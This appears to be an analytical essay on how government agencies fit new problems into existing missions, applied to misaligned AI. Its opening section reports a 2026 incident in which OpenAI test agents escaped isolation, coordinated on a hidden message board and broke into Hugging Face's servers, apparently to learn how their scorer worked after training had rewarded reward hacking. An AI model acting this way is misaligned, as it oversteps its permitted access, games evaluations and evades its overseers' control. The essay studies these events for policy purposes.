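# How Government Agencies Fit New Problems into Existing Missions, and What This Predicts for Misaligned AI

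## What agencies do, and the prediction about misaligned AI

A government agency is an organization that a legislature or a head of government sets up to do a particular kind of public work. A statute gives it powers and duties, and a budget pays for its staff. Most of the staff are trained in one field or a few, and over the years they settle into routines, such as forms, inspection schedules, legal tests, and habits of deciding which cases deserve attention. These routines let thousands of people act consistently, but they also lead staff to approach new problems with questions developed for older ones.

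Scholars of organizations have long observed that agencies tend to define a new problem by the laws, skills and routines they already have. Their explanations include bureaucratic politics, agency culture, the garbage-can model, the competency trap and sensemaking. The pattern matters more now because in 2026 AI systems broke into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to, and existing agencies had to decide what kind of event that was.

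### Mission, core task and jurisdiction

A statute might charge a city's restaurant inspectorate with protecting the public from unsafe food. The inspectorate's *mission*, the purpose that the agency and its staff accept as theirs, may be narrower. The inspectors may well say their purpose is "clean kitchens". An agency's *core task* is the work that its front-line staff do every day, and on which it trains, promotes and judges them. Here that means visiting kitchens, checking refrigerator temperatures and writing down a score. An agency's *jurisdiction* is the range of matters over which it has legal authority. The inspectorate's jurisdiction covers premises where someone prepares food for sale, but not the farm that grew the food or the company that delivers it.

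An agency's jurisdiction can expand without any change in the law. As late as 2017, no US federal agency had clear jurisdiction over cybersecurity breaches, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen (2017). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had still become the leading enforcer. It brought cases against hacked companies on the theory that weak security was an "unfair" practice. Wyndham Hotels challenged this use of the law, but a federal appeals court upheld the commission's authority in 2015. An agency that applies an old statute to a new problem also applies the statute's view of the problem. In these cases, the FTC treated the hacked company as a business that had wronged its customers.

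### Absorption and how to recognize it

*Absorption* means handling a new problem with the agency's existing definitions, tools and measures of success. The alternative is *mission redefinition*, a lasting change in an agency's tasks, staff, tools and measures of success in response to a new problem. Agencies rarely announce which of the two they are doing, so it helps to put the same four questions to every case:

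1. Does the agency give the problem an old name?
2. Does it use an old tool?
3. Does it judge the result by an old measure of success?
4. Does it thereby drop a feature of the problem that matters?

If the answers to the questions about name, tool and measure are all yes, the agency has absorbed the problem. The answer to the question about the dropped feature shows whether absorption does any harm.

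Suppose people in the imaginary city start having severe allergic reactions to meals they ordered through a delivery app. The restaurants list allergens on their own menus, but the app shortens each menu to fit a phone screen and cuts the warnings. The inspectors already have a category called "food-safety violation", so they file each case there under the restaurant that cooked the meal, then inspect and score its kitchen. A year later, every kitchen they inspected has a good score, but people are still going to the hospital because the app is still cutting the warnings. No inspector has examined the app, which is outside the inspectorate's jurisdiction.

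The inspectorate would have handled food trucks better, because it can inspect and score a truck as a kitchen without losing anything important. Absorption is often sensible and takes little extra work. *The Digital Gorilla (2026)*, which argues for new ways of thinking about AI policy, concedes that policymakers often succeed by drawing on established frameworks instead of starting from scratch. To redefine its mission in response to the allergy cases, the inspectorate would need authority over the delivery company, staff who can test software, and a count of allergic reactions in place of kitchen scores. It would also have to keep all this up after newspapers stopped covering the cases.

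### Misalignment and misuse

*Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer asks a system to fix some software so that it passes its tests, and the system rewrites the tests instead. *Misuse* is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a criminal having a system write ransomware. The two can cause the same damage, and a victim may be unable to tell them apart.

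But they call for different remedies. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sort the ways AI could do severe harm by which party, if any, has bad intent, because the remedies depend on who does. To prevent misuse, the developer has to stop a person, so it teaches the system to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious users, reserves dangerous abilities for vetted customers and guards the system against theft. Misalignment involves no such person, so the developer has to change the system through better-supervised training. Because that training may fail, the developer also has to limit what the system can reach and monitor what it does.

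Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to government in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. This problem originates inside the system, whereas misuse comes from outside it, and they conclude that regulators should keep separate frameworks for the two.

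Misuse and misalignment are not completely separate problems. Shah and colleagues take much of their plan for restraining a misaligned system from computer security, where defenders already know how to limit an untrustworthy employee. They also allow for mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it. An agency with expertise in network security therefore already has some of the knowledge needed to address misalignment. But work on one problem can also make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think that techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants, so an agency that counted only misuse would record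 some progress on alignment as a loss.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks step by step, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got online and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The news site CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI concluded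 the event was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Specialists call an event like this a *loss-of-control incident*, meaning that an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, beyond the limits set for it. This was a new kind of event. As recently as February, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had reported a real-world cyberattack that an AI system carried out from start to finish.

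OpenAI's findings show why the usual defenses against misuse cover only part of such a case. Filters that screen for dangerous hacking work would have flagged these tests, because the assigned task was a hacking exercise, but OpenAI had switched the filters off to measure what the models could do. In May, however, OpenAI had given another agent a spreadsheet to complete, and that agent also tried to break through its restrictions, to fetch files it could not reach. A filter on users' requests would not have flagged the spreadsheet task.

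The causes lay earlier, in training and in the design of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behavior to reward hacking, in which a system earns its training reward in a way the developer did not intend. Attempts to cheat by probing off-limits systems became more common during a training run that fed into the main model behind the attack, and the training rewarded some of them. The test's 898 problems also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's plan therefore covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company is isolating its research computers more strictly and extending the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It is also training the models to stop or ask when a task turns out to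 be impossible, and drawing up rules on when staff must escalate signs of misalignment and who may halt a run.

It is uncertain how far improved training will prevent such behavior. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one. A regulator could not order an established fix for misalignment, as a network security regulator often can for a security flaw.

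Something close to absorption had already happened inside OpenAI. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal service in early July, the company's security staff opened a security incident. They blocked a route the agents had used, withdrew exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. The response's leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board, although an internal team had seen activity on an earlier version in May. By July 8 the agents had built another board. The security staff handled the intrusion soundly, but they did not address the fact that it came from the company's own models, which were about to return to the same test.

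The public names for the event varied just as much. OpenAI (2026) filed its first statement, on July 21, under "Security" and described a "security incident". Five weeks later the company wrote at length about misalignment and conceded that such behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A week after the first statement, experts warned in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that ransomware crews and intelligence agencies might soon have the same abilities, which frames the event as a warning about misuse. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute objected to that reading in a post that Common Dreams quoted: "The AI itself was the attacker." Criminal law offers no ready label either. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, call the systems deviant, not criminal, because they broke rules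 without the intent that criminal terms imply.

### The prediction

Given how agencies absorb new problems, one would expect the following. When evidence appears that an AI system has pursued goals or used means that nobody gave it, existing agencies will recast the event as a problem of cybersecurity, consumer protection or misuse. They will apply the tools of those fields and judge the outcome by the measures of those fields. In doing so they will drop the feature that made the event new, which is that the system acted without instruction, for reasons that lie in how its developer built and trained it. Applied to an event like the Hugging Face break-in, the four questions would have these answers:

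| Recast as | Old name | Old tool | Old measure of success | Feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Network intrusion | Patches, incident reports, stricter isolation | Speed of detection, number of flaws closed | The intruder was the developer's own system, and training had rewarded similar behavior |
| Consumer protection | Unsafe or misdescribed product | Subpoena, settlement, penalty | Cases won, money recovered for customers | The model that led the attack was never on sale |
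| Misuse | Dangerous tool in the wrong hands | User screening, limits on access | Number of bans and refusals | No user asked for the attack |

The expectation has support beyond organizational theory. Regulation that sorts AI systems by risk aims mainly at foreseeable misuse and safety failures, and much less at misalignment, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control. Mandates differ between countries, though. Uuk and colleagues note that the remit of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The American response to the events of 2026, which included a letter from 15 state attorneys general and a subpoena from Alabama's, is the first substantial test of the expectation.

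A cybersecurity response does not by itself confirm the prediction, because Hugging Face did suffer a break-in and any competent official would want the hole closed. The prediction holds if the response ends there, but fails if an agency keeps treating the system's own conduct as the problem. Such an agency would do four things: require developers to test for actions that nobody requested, have the power to hold back a system that fails, employ people who understand these tests, and report how often systems overstep their limits. The basis for this kind of response existed within days. On July 27, CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presented the incident as misalignment in the real world and called the alignment of advanced models an unsolved scientific challenge. An agency adopting that reading in a speech would be weak evidence against the prediction,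 but writing it into its rules and hiring would be strong evidence.

Officials might also consider misalignment and set it aside for good reasons. The legal scholar Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the lesson of the breach was not that AI had gone rogue, and that self-serving hype was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible", chiefly because the experiments were artificial. They advised regulators neither to dismiss the risk nor to take resources away from better-established risks. The July break-in came after those systems and happened on real servers, so it weakens the objection about artificial experiments. Still, an agency that published its own assessment of the evidence and then chose a cybersecurity program would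 be a poor example of absorbing a new problem out of habit, and several such agencies would put the prediction in doubt.

Congress could create a new agency instead of relying on existing ones. Whether that counted against the prediction would depend on the new agency's core task. If its staff came from cybersecurity offices and spent their days on intrusion reports, the agency would still be treating misaligned AI as a cybersecurity problem.

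## Bureaucratic politics: which agency claims a new problem

An agency must get responsibility for a new problem before it can fit the problem into its mission, and often several agencies have a plausible claim to it. Political scientists call the bargaining within a government that settles these claims *bureaucratic politics*.

### From event to response

When no statute clearly assigns an event to anyone, officials at various agencies claim it or disclaim it. Those who claim it describe it to fit the powers they already have. Once one claim prevails, the government responds with that agency's tools.

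Human cloning went through these steps in the United States. In January 1998, less than a year after scientists in Scotland had presented Dolly, a cloned sheep, the physicist Richard Seed announced a plan to clone people. No federal statute dealt with human cloning, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before companies may sell them, soon announced that it already had authority over the matter. Price (1998) observed in *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?* that the agency had not specified which provision of the law it meant. According to California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable*, FDA officials classed cloned embryos as biological products for treating infertility, and also as "drugs", because the embryos would affect the body through pregnancy. Hudson and Javitt (2004) recount in *FDA Regulation of Human Reproductive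 Cloning* that, on that basis, the agency wrote to researchers that they had to submit an investigational new drug application before trying to clone a person, the same filing a company makes before it first tries a new medicine on people.

The FDA had fit cloning into its existing work, using an existing name, an existing tool and its usual measure of success, patient safety. Reviewers of a drug application judge whether a treatment is safe and effective. They cannot reject a safe procedure on the grounds that copying a human being is wrong, although that objection was a large part of the public controversy. Lars Noah, a law professor, called the FDA's position a "remarkable claim". The position did, however, put an obstacle in front of would-be cloners when Congress had passed no law on cloning.

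### Allison's two models

The best-known explanation of such behavior comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, whose *Essence of Decision* (1971) analyzes the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Allison offered two alternatives to historians' usual account, which treated each government as if it were one person who weighed the options and chose the best.

The *organizational-process model* treats a government as a loose alliance of large organizations, each with its own responsibilities and standard procedures. They need these procedures because hundreds of people can act together reliably only if they have rehearsed what to do. In a new situation, an organization uses whichever rehearsed routine fits most closely. Leaders can choose among the routines and make small changes, but they cannot create a new one quickly. An organization's current behavior is therefore the best predictor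 of what it will do next.

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether a "surgical" air strike could destroy the Soviet missiles and little else. Air Force planners worked from an existing plan for a large bombardment to accompany an invasion, and proposed around 500 sorties, although there were only about 40 known missile sites. They had also classified the missiles as mobile, so the commander would not promise that a small strike would hit them all. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving a missile took six days, but Kennedy had already settled on a naval blockade.

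In the *governmental-politics model*, policy results from bargaining among senior officials who see different parts of a problem and have different interests to protect. The outcome may be one none of them proposed. Allison's account of the flights that found the missiles draws on both models.

The CIA had been photographing Cuba from the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of most weapons. On September 9 China shot down a U-2 that the United States had lent to the Chinese Nationalists. The interagency committee that approved U-2 flights feared that another loss would end the program, so it restricted flights over Cuba and steered them away from the island's western end, where Soviet antiaircraft missiles were almost ready. By October 4, reports from agents and the layout of the antiaircraft sites suggested that the Soviets were putting long-range missiles in the west, and the committee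 approved a flight there.

That flight took place ten days later. The Defense Department argued that a pilot who might well be shot down should be an officer in uniform, so the Air Force should take over. The CIA replied that the flight was an intelligence operation and so belonged to the CIA, whose planes were also better protected against missiles. The State Department wanted a less risky option, such as drones. On October 9 the Air Force won the job, but its first attempt apparently failed when the plane's engine lost power. After more argument, Air Force pilots trained on the CIA's planes, and on October 14 one of them photographed the missiles.

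The Air Force and the CIA were talking about the same flight over the same sites. It was the Air Force's if it was a military mission over hostile territory, and the CIA's if it was espionage. In the final arrangement, one agency's pilots flew the other's aircraft. Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* describes this kind of outcome, in which a decision that looks like a coordinated move by one government may be a shaky compromise between rivals inside it.

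### Which problems agencies want

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, also argued that agencies fight for their *organizational essence*, the dominant group's view of what the agency's missions and capabilities should be. For the Air Force, that was flying combat aircraft. Officials defend the tasks central to this essence most fiercely and are fairly indifferent to the rest, though they may accept a marginal task if leaving it to a rival would threaten a central one. The Air Force and the CIA had more at stake than a single flight over Cuba, because they had long disputed control of U-2 intelligence as a whole.

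Scholars disagree about how eager agencies are for new work. The economist William Niskanen, in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), assumed that senior officials try to enlarge their budgets because their salary, staff, reputation and power tend to grow with the budget. On this view, an agency should try to claim a new problem because it can use the problem to argue for more money.

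The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), thought that agencies care at least as much about autonomy as about budgets. By autonomy he meant a jurisdiction that rivals do not contest and outsiders do not closely supervise. Officials who want autonomy welcome tasks that nobody else performs, but avoid tasks that they would have to share, that could bring scandal or hostile constituencies, or that differ much from what their staff already do. J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the FBI until 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement even though the work would have justified a larger budget, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt its agents. In The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, John DiIulio, a former student of Wilson's, recalls that Wilson rejected the view that regulators try to maximize their budgets. Wilson argued that officials with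 room to choose also respond to workload, their colleagues' opinions and their own convictions.

Agencies have a practical reason to guard their autonomy. In *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, Drezner (2000) argues that agencies built around a strong idea of their purpose face a tradeoff between surviving and thriving, and that those more insulated from other bureaucracies are more likely to survive.

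Niskanen and Wilson would both expect an agency to claim a well-funded task that nobody else wants and its staff already know how to do. They would disagree about misaligned AI, because responsibility for it would cut across computer security, consumer protection and technical standards. A regulator's failure could also be very public, and few agencies employ people who can test an AI system for actions that nobody requested. Niskanen's budget-seeking agency would claim the whole problem and ask for money to hire such testers. Wilson's agency, guarding its autonomy, would claim the familiar part, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, and leave the training that led to it to someone else. Wilson's account therefore more directly predicts absorption.

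### When the FDA claimed new technologies

*Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims* (Maor, 2010) examines when regulators announce that they have authority over a novel technology. It traces the events that led to FDA claims over gene therapy, complex diagnostic tests that laboratories develop themselves, human tissue transplants, and human cloning. Maor's model predicts that an agency will make a claim when its reputation is at stake. This is most likely when the agency learns something new about how serious the technology's harm could be, or when a rival regulator either tries to formalize its own authority or fails to do so despite being officially required to.

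The history of all four technologies supported Maor's model, in which a regulator claims a new technology once staying silent threatens its standing more than stepping forward does. This behavior fits neither Niskanen nor Wilson exactly. An agency seeking a larger budget would have little reason to wait for bad news or a rival's move before claiming a promising technology, while an agency that cared only about avoiding risk might retreat when the dangers became clearer.

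However, this evidence covers only one agency and four technologies that it eventually claimed, so it cannot show how often an agency learns of a serious danger and stays out. Cigarettes, which were not among the four, are an example. The surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but for three more decades the FDA maintained that it had no authority over cigarettes as ordinarily sold. It reversed itself in 1996, after new evidence that manufacturers controlled nicotine levels, and classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency this authority.

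### How the forum fixes the definition

Agencies are not the only institutions that can take up a new problem. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, using magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional records and regulatory data. They distinguish a *policy image*, the way people understand and portray an issue, from a *policy venue*, an institution with authority to decide it. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), a summary of the project, they argue that different venues can be receptive to different definitions of the same issue at the same time. The choice of venue therefore largely determines how the problem is defined.

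In 1957 officials at the Department of Agriculture persuaded others that they could wipe out the fire ant, and the government sprayed pesticides from the air across nearly the entire South. The department existed to help farmers, and it saw pesticides as a cure for pests. Two decades later the public linked pesticides with cancer and toxic waste, and authority over them had moved to the Environmental Protection Agency.

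People who dislike the prevailing definition of a problem can look for another forum. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones attribute the multibillion-dollar tobacco settlement of the 1990s mostly to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. The state sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers. Individual smokers had generally lost in court because juries held that they had chosen to smoke, but that reasoning didn't apply to the state. Other states copied the approach.

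*Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper on fifty years of British nuclear power, found some support for the theory's claim that image and venue interact, but also found weaknesses in the model. The first assignment of a new problem deserves attention because a definition can last for decades once an agency and its allies have built their work around it.

### Presidents and loose models

Theories of bureaucratic politics can understate how much control elected leaders have. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that presidents choose who takes part in decisions and set the rules. A president appoints the heads of agencies, decides whose advice to hear, shapes budgets and can move a task or create a new body for it, as President Trump did with an AI task force in October 2026. Krasner argued that agencies make policy on their own mainly where the president is not paying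 attention. The theory also gives politicians an excuse, since voters cannot fairly punish a president for decisions that agencies made.

Krasner re-examined the missile crisis and attributed only five of the ten days' delay in October to the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force. Engine failure and bad weather caused the rest. The September restrictions on U-2 flights reflected a national concern that all such flights might be lost, and they protected Kennedy's own policy on Cuba. Advisers also did not simply speak for their departments. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was far less warlike than the generals, and Robert Kennedy had influence because he was the president's brother. Tallo's later dissertation, which covers American presidents and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also examines how leaders include bureaucracies in foreign policy or shut them out.

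The McNamara example also shows a weakness in the theory, which can explain either choice afterward and so predicts neither. If McNamara had sided with the generals, Allison could have attributed this to his office, and since he did not, Allison could appeal to his personal convictions. Two decades after Krasner, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the models' internal logic and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". The governmental-politics model includes so many factors that it rules out very little. The organizational-process model assumes too readily that simple routines produce simple behavior, when an organization can combine them into quite sophisticated action. Allison published a revised edition with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought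 it left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. Hoyt, writing after these critiques, still described bureaucratic politics as the most visible and elaborated framework for studying how small groups make foreign policy.

Part of Allison's account survives these objections. Krasner conceded that a president with little time may have to accept the options agencies have ready, as Kennedy did with the Air Force's estimate. Krasner also found Allison more convincing on how agencies carry out decisions than on how presidents make them. Kennedy followed the blockade closely, yet the Navy was using it to practice antisubmarine operations and forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before he knew the two sides had made contact.

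A president who pays attention to a new problem can decide which agency gets the work and overrule that agency's first description of it, but can do much less to change what the agency's staff are able to do in the first weeks or months. The theory is most reliable for problems that reach an agency while the president is busy with something else, and it predicts the methods of the response better than the choice of agency.

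## Core tasks and culture: why agencies resist unfamiliar work

A president can assign an agency a new problem in an afternoon, but the people who have to deal with it learned their work over years. James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) starts with those people, whom Wilson called operators. They are the inspectors, agents, claims clerks and foresters who do the work an agency exists to do. Wilson argued that their daily work explains more about an agency than its organization chart does.

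### How daily work becomes a culture

Statutes usually leave part of the operators' job undefined. The law that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces covers both accidents and disease. An inspector can spot a missing guardrail and write it up the same morning, but showing that a solvent is making workers ill takes air samples, laboratory work and a medical argument that the employer will contest. Inspectors therefore concentrated on safety hazards like missing guardrails, even where health hazards like solvents were the greater danger.

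Professional training narrows the job further. At the FTC, lawyers preferred cases with clear evidence of wrongdoing, which they could win in a reasonable time, while economists pressed for cases against the practices that cost consumers most. An agency's early years also matter, because the founders choose the first staff, who train their successors. Hoover built the FBI around respectable-looking agents who got their information by interviewing citizens, and he imposed strict rules to keep them out of scandal.

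Over time these influences produce what Wilson called a culture, a "persistent, patterned way of thinking" about an agency's central tasks and the relationships among its people. An agency has what he called a sense of mission when nearly everyone in it shares and approves of the culture.

Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) describes how training produces such agreement. Kaufman studied how the US Forest Service got consistent decisions from nearly 800 rangers, each running a district far from Washington, under pressure from local ranchers and loggers. The Service controlled rangers partly through inspections, daily work diaries, and a thick manual that settled many decisions in advance. But it also shaped what they wanted. It hired mostly forestry graduates, moved them between districts before they could put down local roots, and filled senior posts from within. By the time rangers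 had real discretion, most chose what headquarters would have ordered. Kaufman admired this, but also warned that people who think so much alike may be slow to adapt.

The sociologist Philip Selznick wrote in *Leadership in Administration* (1957) that an organization's history gives it a *distinctive competence*, something it does unusually well because its people have committed themselves to doing it. The same commitment can make them unsuited to other work. One of Selznick's examples was a company known for finely made boats that tried to mass-produce cheap ones. Its managers and craftsmen kept building to their old standard, so the company moved the new work to a separate site and hired different people.

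Wilson argued that culture affects government agencies in three ways. Operators put less energy into tasks outside the culture, members of rival cultures within an agency fight over which will dominate, and agencies resist new tasks that seem incompatible with their culture. These effects are stronger when the culture is more uniform.

The Social Security Administration is one example of this resistance. Its staff took such pride in getting pensions to old people on time that they cheered when the agency extended its opening hours into nights and weekends. Then Congress gave them disability benefits to administer, so they had to judge whether each applicant was unable to work. According to a review of Wilson's book by the policy consultant who writes as davekasten, the agency then missed deadlines, its morale collapsed, and it had a long conflict with Congress. The Agriculture Department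 tried to give away the food stamp program, although it made up two-thirds of the department's budget.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's pollution

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a poor, flood-prone river basin. Its duties ranged from flood control and electrification to fighting malaria and reversing erosion, as Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* recounts. Power engineers who measured success by plentiful, cheap electricity came to dominate the agency, although its duties might have made it a leader in protecting the environment. From the 1950s, the engineers met rising demand mainly by burning coal, much of it from strip mines.

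In the 1970s, TVA's engineers met new limits on sulfur dioxide largely by building taller smokestacks. A tall stack spreads the gas over a wider area, so the air near the plant can meet the standard while the plant emits as much as before. This was a fairly pure case of absorption, because the engineers treated pollution as a problem of plant design and judged the result by readings near the plant, which did not measure the total sulfur emitted.

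By then Fred Harris, a former senator from Oklahoma, had suggested using TVA as a model for reforming private utilities. But American Heritage's *TVA It Ain't What It Used to Be* described a revolt against TVA in its own region by farmers, ratepayers and owners of strip-mined land. TVA agreed to cut its sulfur emissions by about half only after environmental groups and state governments sued and President Carter appointed a new chairman, S. David Freeman, from outside the agency.

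Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of TVA's early years, put more weight on outside allies. TVA had promised to work through local institutions, so it ran its farm programs through the region's agricultural colleges. The staff in charge of those programs took on the colleges' views and persuaded TVA to buy less of the land around its reservoirs for public use. Colignon's *Power Plays* later disputed this reading and attributed TVA's development to political struggles over the New Deal and electric power. If either is right, some of what looks like an engineers' culture began as a bargain with powerful outsiders.

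### The FBI and drug enforcement

The FBI was reluctant to take on drugs partly because Hoover feared corruption, and partly because drug cases required a different kind of investigation. An FBI agent typically began with a crime that someone had reported, such as a bank robbery, and interviewed people until the evidence pointed to a suspect. Drug sales rarely have a victim who complains, so narcotics agents produced their own evidence by buying drugs, either undercover or through an informant, and arresting the seller. An FBI file on a 1977 study of taking over drug enforcement lists this "buy-bust" approach among the obstacles, along with the bureau's lack of undercover experience and possible corruption among drug agents. Wilson, who had advised both the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the FBI's director, compared the two kinds of agent in *The Investigators* (1978).

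That September the Justice Department tried putting both kinds of agent on the same teams, according to *FBI-DEA Task Forces* (1982), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Task forces in Chicago, New York and Los Angeles, with a total of 21 agents from each agency, were to pursue organized-crime figures in the drug trade. FBI agents would trace the money, and DEA agents would supply their knowledge of trafficking.

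The DEA drew up the lists of possible targets, and FBI supervisors in all three cities came to believe that it had deliberately picked people nobody could catch. After six months the agencies replaced five of the six supervisors. Relations improved, but the FBI agents now worked as ordinary drug investigators, buying drugs and arresting sellers. Neither New York nor Chicago produced a financial case. DEA agents complained that the FBI's interviews got in the way. One target had learned of the investigation from an associate the FBI had questioned. FBI agents replied that the DEA rewarded arrests and seizures, which gave its staff little reason to trace drug money. The department ended the program in August 1979.

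All this fits Wilson's second and third consequences closely, but the Los Angeles task force, whose agents came from the same two agencies, kept going and made successful cases. Its supervisor credited the team's greater freedom to follow leads and choose targets, so the agents' rules mattered as well as the habits they brought. GAO also relied heavily on interviews because the Justice Department restricted access to the files, and people who have just failed together may be quick to call themselves incompatible.

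In January 1982 the attorney general ended the standoff by giving the FBI authority over drug crimes alongside the DEA, as well as general supervision of drug enforcement. The two workforces were not merged, and the DEA remained a separate agency and, according to its own history (DEA 2021), the principal enforcer.

### The FBI and the CIA before September 2001

The political scientist Amy Zegart asks in *Spying Blind* (2007) why American intelligence agencies adapted so poorly to terrorism after the Cold War, although their leaders had recognized the threat. The FBI formally made terrorism its top priority in 1998. On September 11, 2001, only 6 percent of its personnel were working on it, and new agents still got more time for vacation than for counterterrorism training. A few weeks earlier, an internal review had given all 56 of the bureau's US field offices failing grades on counterterrorism.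 One official described the prevailing attitude to Zegart as "Real men don't type," and agents valued searching houses more than searching databases.

In January 2000, CIA officers watched a gathering of al Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, held a U.S. visa. The agency did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001, nineteen days before he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA had had little need to keep foreign terrorists out of the country during the Cold War, so it had no training program or settled procedure for doing so.

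To test whether anyone could have known that reform was needed, Zegart traced what happened to every unclassified recommendation for intelligence reform from 1991 to 2001. The recommendations came from a dozen studies by bipartisan commissions, government bodies and think tanks, including the FBI's own strategic plan. Of the more than 500 recommendations, 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. Before the September 11 attacks, 35 of these took full effect, 268 led to no action, and the other 37 fell in between.

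The studies all predate the attacks, so the count answers the objection that the agencies' failings were visible only in hindsight. It is weaker evidence about the cause. It weights trivial and vital proposals equally, omits at least six classified reports, and has no benchmark, such as the share of similar recommendations that a domestic department carries out in a normal decade. It also does not separate resistance inside the agencies from inaction by Congress or the White House. Zegart blames culture, but also promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work and a structure that left nobody able to move money and people to the most urgent threat.

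### Is culture more than a name for the behavior?

If the only evidence of an agency's culture is that its staff neglect a task, culture cannot explain the neglect. William Niskanen raised a version of this problem in *Getting Down to Details*, his review of Wilson's book in *Reason*. He wrote that Wilson's categories explain differences between agencies only if one can tell beforehand which category an agency belongs in. He also complained that Wilson offered almost as many explanations as facts.

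The remedy is to measure the culture before the new task arrives, using records unrelated to that task. Kaufman came close by documenting how the Forest Service recruited, transferred and promoted its rangers. Zegart has some similar evidence from the FBI's training hours and from the focus on crime among FBI officials who won a prestigious federal award. But such records cannot show whether agents neglected terrorism because they thought it was not real FBI work or because they knew it would not advance their careers.

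Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency with several goals will neglect those that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. These incentives alone would account for OSHA's guardrails, and for the preference for timber over conservation that some observers saw in the Forest Service. If Biber is right, a good measure of the neglected goal should greatly reduce the neglect. But Biber adds that an agency's mission, its history and its staff's professional outlook often keep it from developing that measure, so culture is still part of the explanation.

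Zegart first meant to compare how well different foreign policy agencies had adapted to the end of the Cold War. She gave this up partly because the officials and experts she asked said that none had done particularly well. If agencies with quite different cultures all failed to adapt well, the cause may lie more in something they had in common, such as their structure. In *Implementing Change*, Zegart presents an example by Bendor and Hammond in which nine analysts each watch one kind of terrorist group in one region and answer "yes" if they see rising activity.

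| Groups watched | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Qaeda affiliates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iran affiliates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffiliated groups | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a bureau chief reports concern if at least two of the bureau's three analysts do, and the director warns the president if at least two of the three chiefs do. If each bureau covers a region, only the chief for Region A reports concern, so the director doesn't warn the president. If each bureau covers one kind of group instead, the chiefs for al Qaeda and Iran both report concern, and the director does warn the president. The analysts and their evidence are identical in both cases, so the outcome changes because of how the bureaus are divided, without anyone resisting the work.

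### Does Congress cause the resistance?

Other political scientists would say that agencies stick to familiar work because the congressional committees that write their statutes and set their budgets want it done, and punish officials who drift away from it. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran made this case in 1983 using the FTC, which had seemed to be outside congressional control until Congress restricted it around 1980. They argued that the commission had been following its Senate overseers all along, and that the shift came from a change in the subcommittee's membership.

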